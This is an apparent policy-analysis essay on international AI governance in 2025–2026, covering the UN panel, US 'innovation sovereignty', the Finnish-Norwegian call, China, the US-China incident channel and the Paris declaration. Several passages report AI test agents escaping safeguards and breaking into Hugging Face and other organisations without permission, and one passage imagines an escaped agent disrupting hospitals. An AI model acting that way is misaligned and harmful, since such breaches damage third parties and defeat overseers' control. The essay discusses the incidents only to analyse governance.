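Any agreement on advanced AI would need the United States, whose companies train many of the leading models. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He wanted countries to rely on their own statesmen and citizens and on "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes that phrase and objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help. The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that an international body would protect them either.

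### The UN panel and dialogue

A month before Kratsios spoke, the General Assembly had created its scientific panel and yearly dialogue on civilian AI. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a former chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, said Kratsios had misrepresented both. "The regulation stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions," he said, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

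The panel and the dialogue cannot make rules, so they offered little basis for the American objection. The Assembly had created both without a vote. But when it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States was therefore objecting even to an advisory role for the UN in AI governance.

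The panel presented its first report in July 2026, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent. The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence for it is clear. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

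All 193 UN members could take part in the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, which leaves governments very little time to build anything on the talks.

### "Innovation sovereignty"

American officials also began to offer other countries an American version of sovereignty. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios combined "the rejection of global governance" with what he called real AI sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Countries would gain this sovereignty largely by adopting American technology.

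Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, developed the idea in June in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026). He attacks the UN for encouraging every country to have a minimum of computers, data and models of its own. He argues that if forty governments each pay for a national AI company, the companies will all sell much the same product in markets too small to support them, and by the time they have copied the current models, American firms will have newer ones. He says countries should instead aim for "innovation sovereignty", which he defines as "the power not to copy what exists, but to create what does not". His example is 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had no large maker of 5G network equipment, so its companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the software that runs over the networks.

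Helberg is probably right that most countries would waste money trying to train frontier models. But the governments he criticises mostly worry that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Suppose imported AI is worth 10 a year to a country and a domestic substitute would be worth 6. If a cut-off would leave the country with nothing, importing is better on average as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 40 per cent. If the cut-off would probably come during a war or a trade dispute, when the country needed AI most, the country might reasonably pay for the substitute even if the chance were much lower.

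The United States itself did not treat dependence as harmless when it refused to rely on the Chinese company Huawei for 5G equipment. Tanner and colleagues also list a July article by Kerry on an American embargo on Anthropic's newest models. Kerry thought the embargo had badly damaged the government's hopes of exporting AI. Only a few countries could be sovereign in Helberg's sense, because only a few invent anything at the frontier. The rest would have the legal authority to regulate AI but would depend on Washington's goodwill to use it.

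### The call for a new institution

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

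On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement that referred to such incidents. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI models reach certain levels of capability.

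The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Nordic and Baltic countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- The rest of Europe: Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- Other regions: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

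France appeared in some press lists but is not on the official one. Britain, the United States, China and India are also missing.

The institution could be quite weak, and none of its functions would require a supranational body. States could ignore its standards. It would convene governments when an AI model crosses a threshold, but it would not decide what they do next. "Enable verification" could mean anything from publishing a test method to sending inspectors into data centres. For the institution to learn that a company had reached a threshold, someone would need at least a duty to report it.

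The burden would fall mainly on countries that did not sign, much as the IAEA's inspection rules of 1956 fell mainly on countries other than the leading nuclear states. Governments with few or no frontier AI companies were proposing rules that would mostly apply to American and Chinese ones. That does not make the proposal wrong, but most signatories would give up little by supporting it.

The United States was already working against new institutions. At the start of September, a White House official said the country would press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). G20 technology ministers then met in North Carolina and agreed by consensus on principles for speeding up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, 2026, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies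 principles*). Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the United States, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

### Kratsios's argument at the Security Council

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed "superintelligence". Kratsios set out the case more fully in the Security Council the next day. According to MeriTalk and dpa-AFX, he argued roughly as follows:

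1. A government's main duty is to make sure that AI benefits its own citizens and protects their liberty.
2. The citizens' elected representatives should therefore make the rules.
3. The United States has already acted. It tests new models with the companies, coordinates the repair of software weaknesses and has clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses.
4. Rapid progress is therefore no reason to pause development or create global structures, and international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance".

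The US objection is mainly about self-government. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios said, and he urged other governments to do the same for their own people. Trump raised the security objection, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promising to stay ahead of China. Neither relied on the fear that inspectors would steal secrets or on the difficulty of punishing a violator. Kratsios did not claim that the rules would be unequal, which is understandable given that he called the United States the leader in the field.

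The third step is weaker than it sounds, because Kratsios was defending the right of legislators to make rules, and the main American measure of the summer was an executive order that contained no such rules. Trump signed it in June. According to Tanner and colleagues, it lets the government see the most powerful models up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

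The fear of drift has some basis, since the IAEA's inspectors gained much wider powers between the 1950s and the 1990s. But each state decided for itself whether to accept the Additional Protocol. The UN has no obvious way to impose a scheme on the United States, which can veto Security Council decisions and ignore General Assembly recommendations. International standards could still put pressure on American companies that sell abroad. That may be what worries the US government, but this pressure would be commercial and diplomatic, and the country would still govern itself.

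Several speakers at the meeting disputed the argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that accountable governments should make the most important decisions, but concluded that this would require international cooperation (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). By then he was proposing his own US-led body. Bengio described a threat "that none can contain alone, and that does not respect the borders we defend". If an American model causes a disaster in Kenya, Kenyans cannot vote on the American rules that allowed it, so self-government can be a reason to join an international agreement as well as a reason to refuse one.

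Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). He also wanted common standards for testing models. A narrow treaty would largely answer Kratsios's objection, because the US Senate could read the whole text before approving it. Checking compliance would be much harder, as the failed bioweapons protocol of 2001 suggests.

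Bengio also answered the claim that companies and countries have to race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature" but "the product of choices". Fearon's two gunslingers also choose to shoot, each because he cannot rely on the other to hold back. Bengio's point is a reason to look for a way out of the race, but a government would still want to know what its rival was doing before it slowed down.

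British foreign minister Ed Miliband said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for an international framework (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Neither government had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call two days earlier.

### China's position

China has supported a role for the UN since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative endorsed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In the same text, China asked AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries where they sell it. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in 2025 that the UN should play the central role. In September 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.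 He said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and of forcing others to choose their technology over China's.

This is the inequality objection, and China has some grounds for it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and its officials describe AI as a race that one side will win. The UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality also appeals to many governments that are not close to Beijing.

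China has also begun to build its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The 29 probably include China, since Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai, which would give China some of the influence that it dislikes in US-led groups.

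It is much less clear how much outside checking China would accept. China already admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has opened some civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, so it does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. But the 2023 initiative did not offer to let foreigners examine Chinese data centres or training records, and the officials' description of the new organisation does not suggest an inspectorate. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could reveal their location or let an outsider switch them off. Nvidia denied that the chips could do either. Some verification researchers want chips to have these functions, so China would probably insist on helping to design any chip that has them.

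The United States rejects a global institution for AI before anyone has proposed detailed powers for it. China welcomes the institution but has not said which of its own decisions or secrets it would give up. Nobody has tested China's offer, partly because the American refusal makes a test unnecessary.

### India and other states that fear exclusion

India's government presents AI as a question of access and national control. At the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi included national sovereignty among his five principles for AI and explained it as people's right to their own data. The summit's declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, supported international cooperation with respect for national sovereignty but was not binding.

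India did not sign the call for a new institution, but it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals. That choice makes sense given India's exclusion from nuclear trade after 1974. Membership may give India better access to technology, whereas an institution with capability thresholds could restrict India before it had caught up. This is an inference from India's history, and its officials may also have other reasons.

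The organisers of the Geneva dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it began. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions were not a vote, but they suggest that many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about others building too much of it.

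The Finnish-Norwegian call seems to take this into account. It includes a promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access, and a goal of scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Kenya and South Africa signed it. But these promises come without money or a timetable, and developing countries have had a similar promise about nuclear technology since 1968. Exclusion can also be more direct. In November 2025 Trump said that he would not invite South Africa to the G20 meetings the United States was hosting in 2026, although it is a member.

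### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States was more willing to talk to its main rival than to the UN. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, partly because both feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

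On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

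Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and disrupts American hospitals. Without a warning from Beijing, Washington may mistake the disruption for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt warning would make retaliation less likely, but Beijing would have to admit a failure and reveal something about what its models can do. The channel could reduce misunderstandings while leaving every decision with the two governments. It would not help with the commitment problem, because neither side would promise to stop building anything.

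A channel also works only if officials use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A short list of incidents that each side must report by set deadlines would make it harder for either to justify staying silent.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November France persuaded a group of governments and companies to sign a declaration on AI safety. The French presidency published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), has a fuller list of signatories than the early press reports. It lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and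 Mistral AI.

Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways to shut them down, even during training and internal use. They promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice. Governments promise whistleblowers a safe and confidential way to report dangers. All the signatories agree to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive. They also commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems, but leave open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

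The Paris Call takes no decisions away from states. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards, which is almost exactly what Kratsios had recommended in September. The United States still did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The refusal comes close to testing the American objection to a global regulator, because the declaration does not create one. It suggests that the United States also dislikes shared standards that are voluntary and national, perhaps because they would slow its companies or give other governments a say in how they test models. But the United States may instead have disliked a particular sentence or the host.

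The French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak. It sets no common limit on risk, so a company could evaluate a model, publish alarming results and still release the model. BetaKit pointed out that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. Both criticisms are fair, but the promise of shutdown mechanisms during training goes further than most earlier government declarations, which dealt mainly with released products.

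### Shenzhen and the G20

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but its account did not specifically mention the military (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

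Bessent's two sentences do not quite match. If humans must be involved in any military decision, a drone may not choose a target alone. If AI is barred only from taking major actions autonomously, the drone might be allowed to, because one strike may not be major. "Involved" could also describe an officer who switches on a swarm and watches. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command two months before Bessent's statement. Those plans are compatible with the looser reading but hard to reconcile with the stricter one.

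At an earlier US-China summit, in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in its written account. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but without a text either government can later deny what it meant. The understanding may still be useful if officials turn it into written instructions.

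Trump sounded a little more open to rules afterwards. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". During the same visit he again opposed globalist regulation. He seems willing to consider rules that he and Xi negotiate without other countries.

The United States asked G20 members to create no new oversight bodies, a request aimed at the leaders' summit due in Miami in December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet there for the fourth time that year.

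The instruments of 2025 and 2026 ask very little of the states that support them.

| Instrument | Supporters | What it binds anyone to do | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly, without a vote | States need do nothing; the panel reports each year | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 signatories | To set up a platform for cooperation | None announced |
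| G20 technology principles, September 2026 | G20 ministers | Nothing enforceable | None |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing; UN members should explore an institution | Proposed, with no details |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | To meet and to keep a channel open, with no public threshold for alerts | None |
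| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Voluntary promises on disclosure, shutdown, evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblowers | Independent evaluators, where appropriate |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | An oral commitment to human involvement in military decisions | None |

### Did the 2026 incidents change any government's position?

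The break-ins were the closest thing yet to a public demonstration of loss of control, and they affected what governments discussed. The Finnish-Norwegian call mentions systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The Paris signatories promised shutdown mechanisms that cover internal use, the stage when the OpenAI agents had escaped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the attack showed the need for better monitoring and disclosure of incidents.

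Governments that reversed themselves are harder to find. Britain may be the best candidate. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, partly because it wanted more clarity on global governance. By November 2026 it had signed the new Paris text and planned to broker a wider agreement. But it also had a new prime minister, and the two texts differ, so the incidents are only one possible cause of the change.

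American policy on international institutions hardly changed. In September 2026 Kratsios repeated his position of a year earlier, with "superintelligence" in place of "AI". The dialogue with China cannot be a response to the break-ins, because Beijing confirmed it in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The incident channel came later and could well be a response, since it deals with this kind of event. China had asked for a stronger UN role long before the break-ins, and it did not offer more access to its companies after them.

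One reason may be that the incidents could be used to support opposing arguments. The Nordic governments took them as evidence that companies need outside supervision. Delangue concluded that defenders need powerful AI too, since Hugging Face had used AI to protect itself. Bessent went further, telling CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" and that American companies should therefore stay at the frontier to defend the country. His claim is wrong about the best-documented attack of the year, which came from OpenAI's agents.

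The damage was also limited, and the companies disclosed much of it themselves. A government that already trusted national supervision could treat this as evidence that it worked. That would be harder after an incident that killed people in another country, because the victims' government would want a say in the rules of the country where the model was built.
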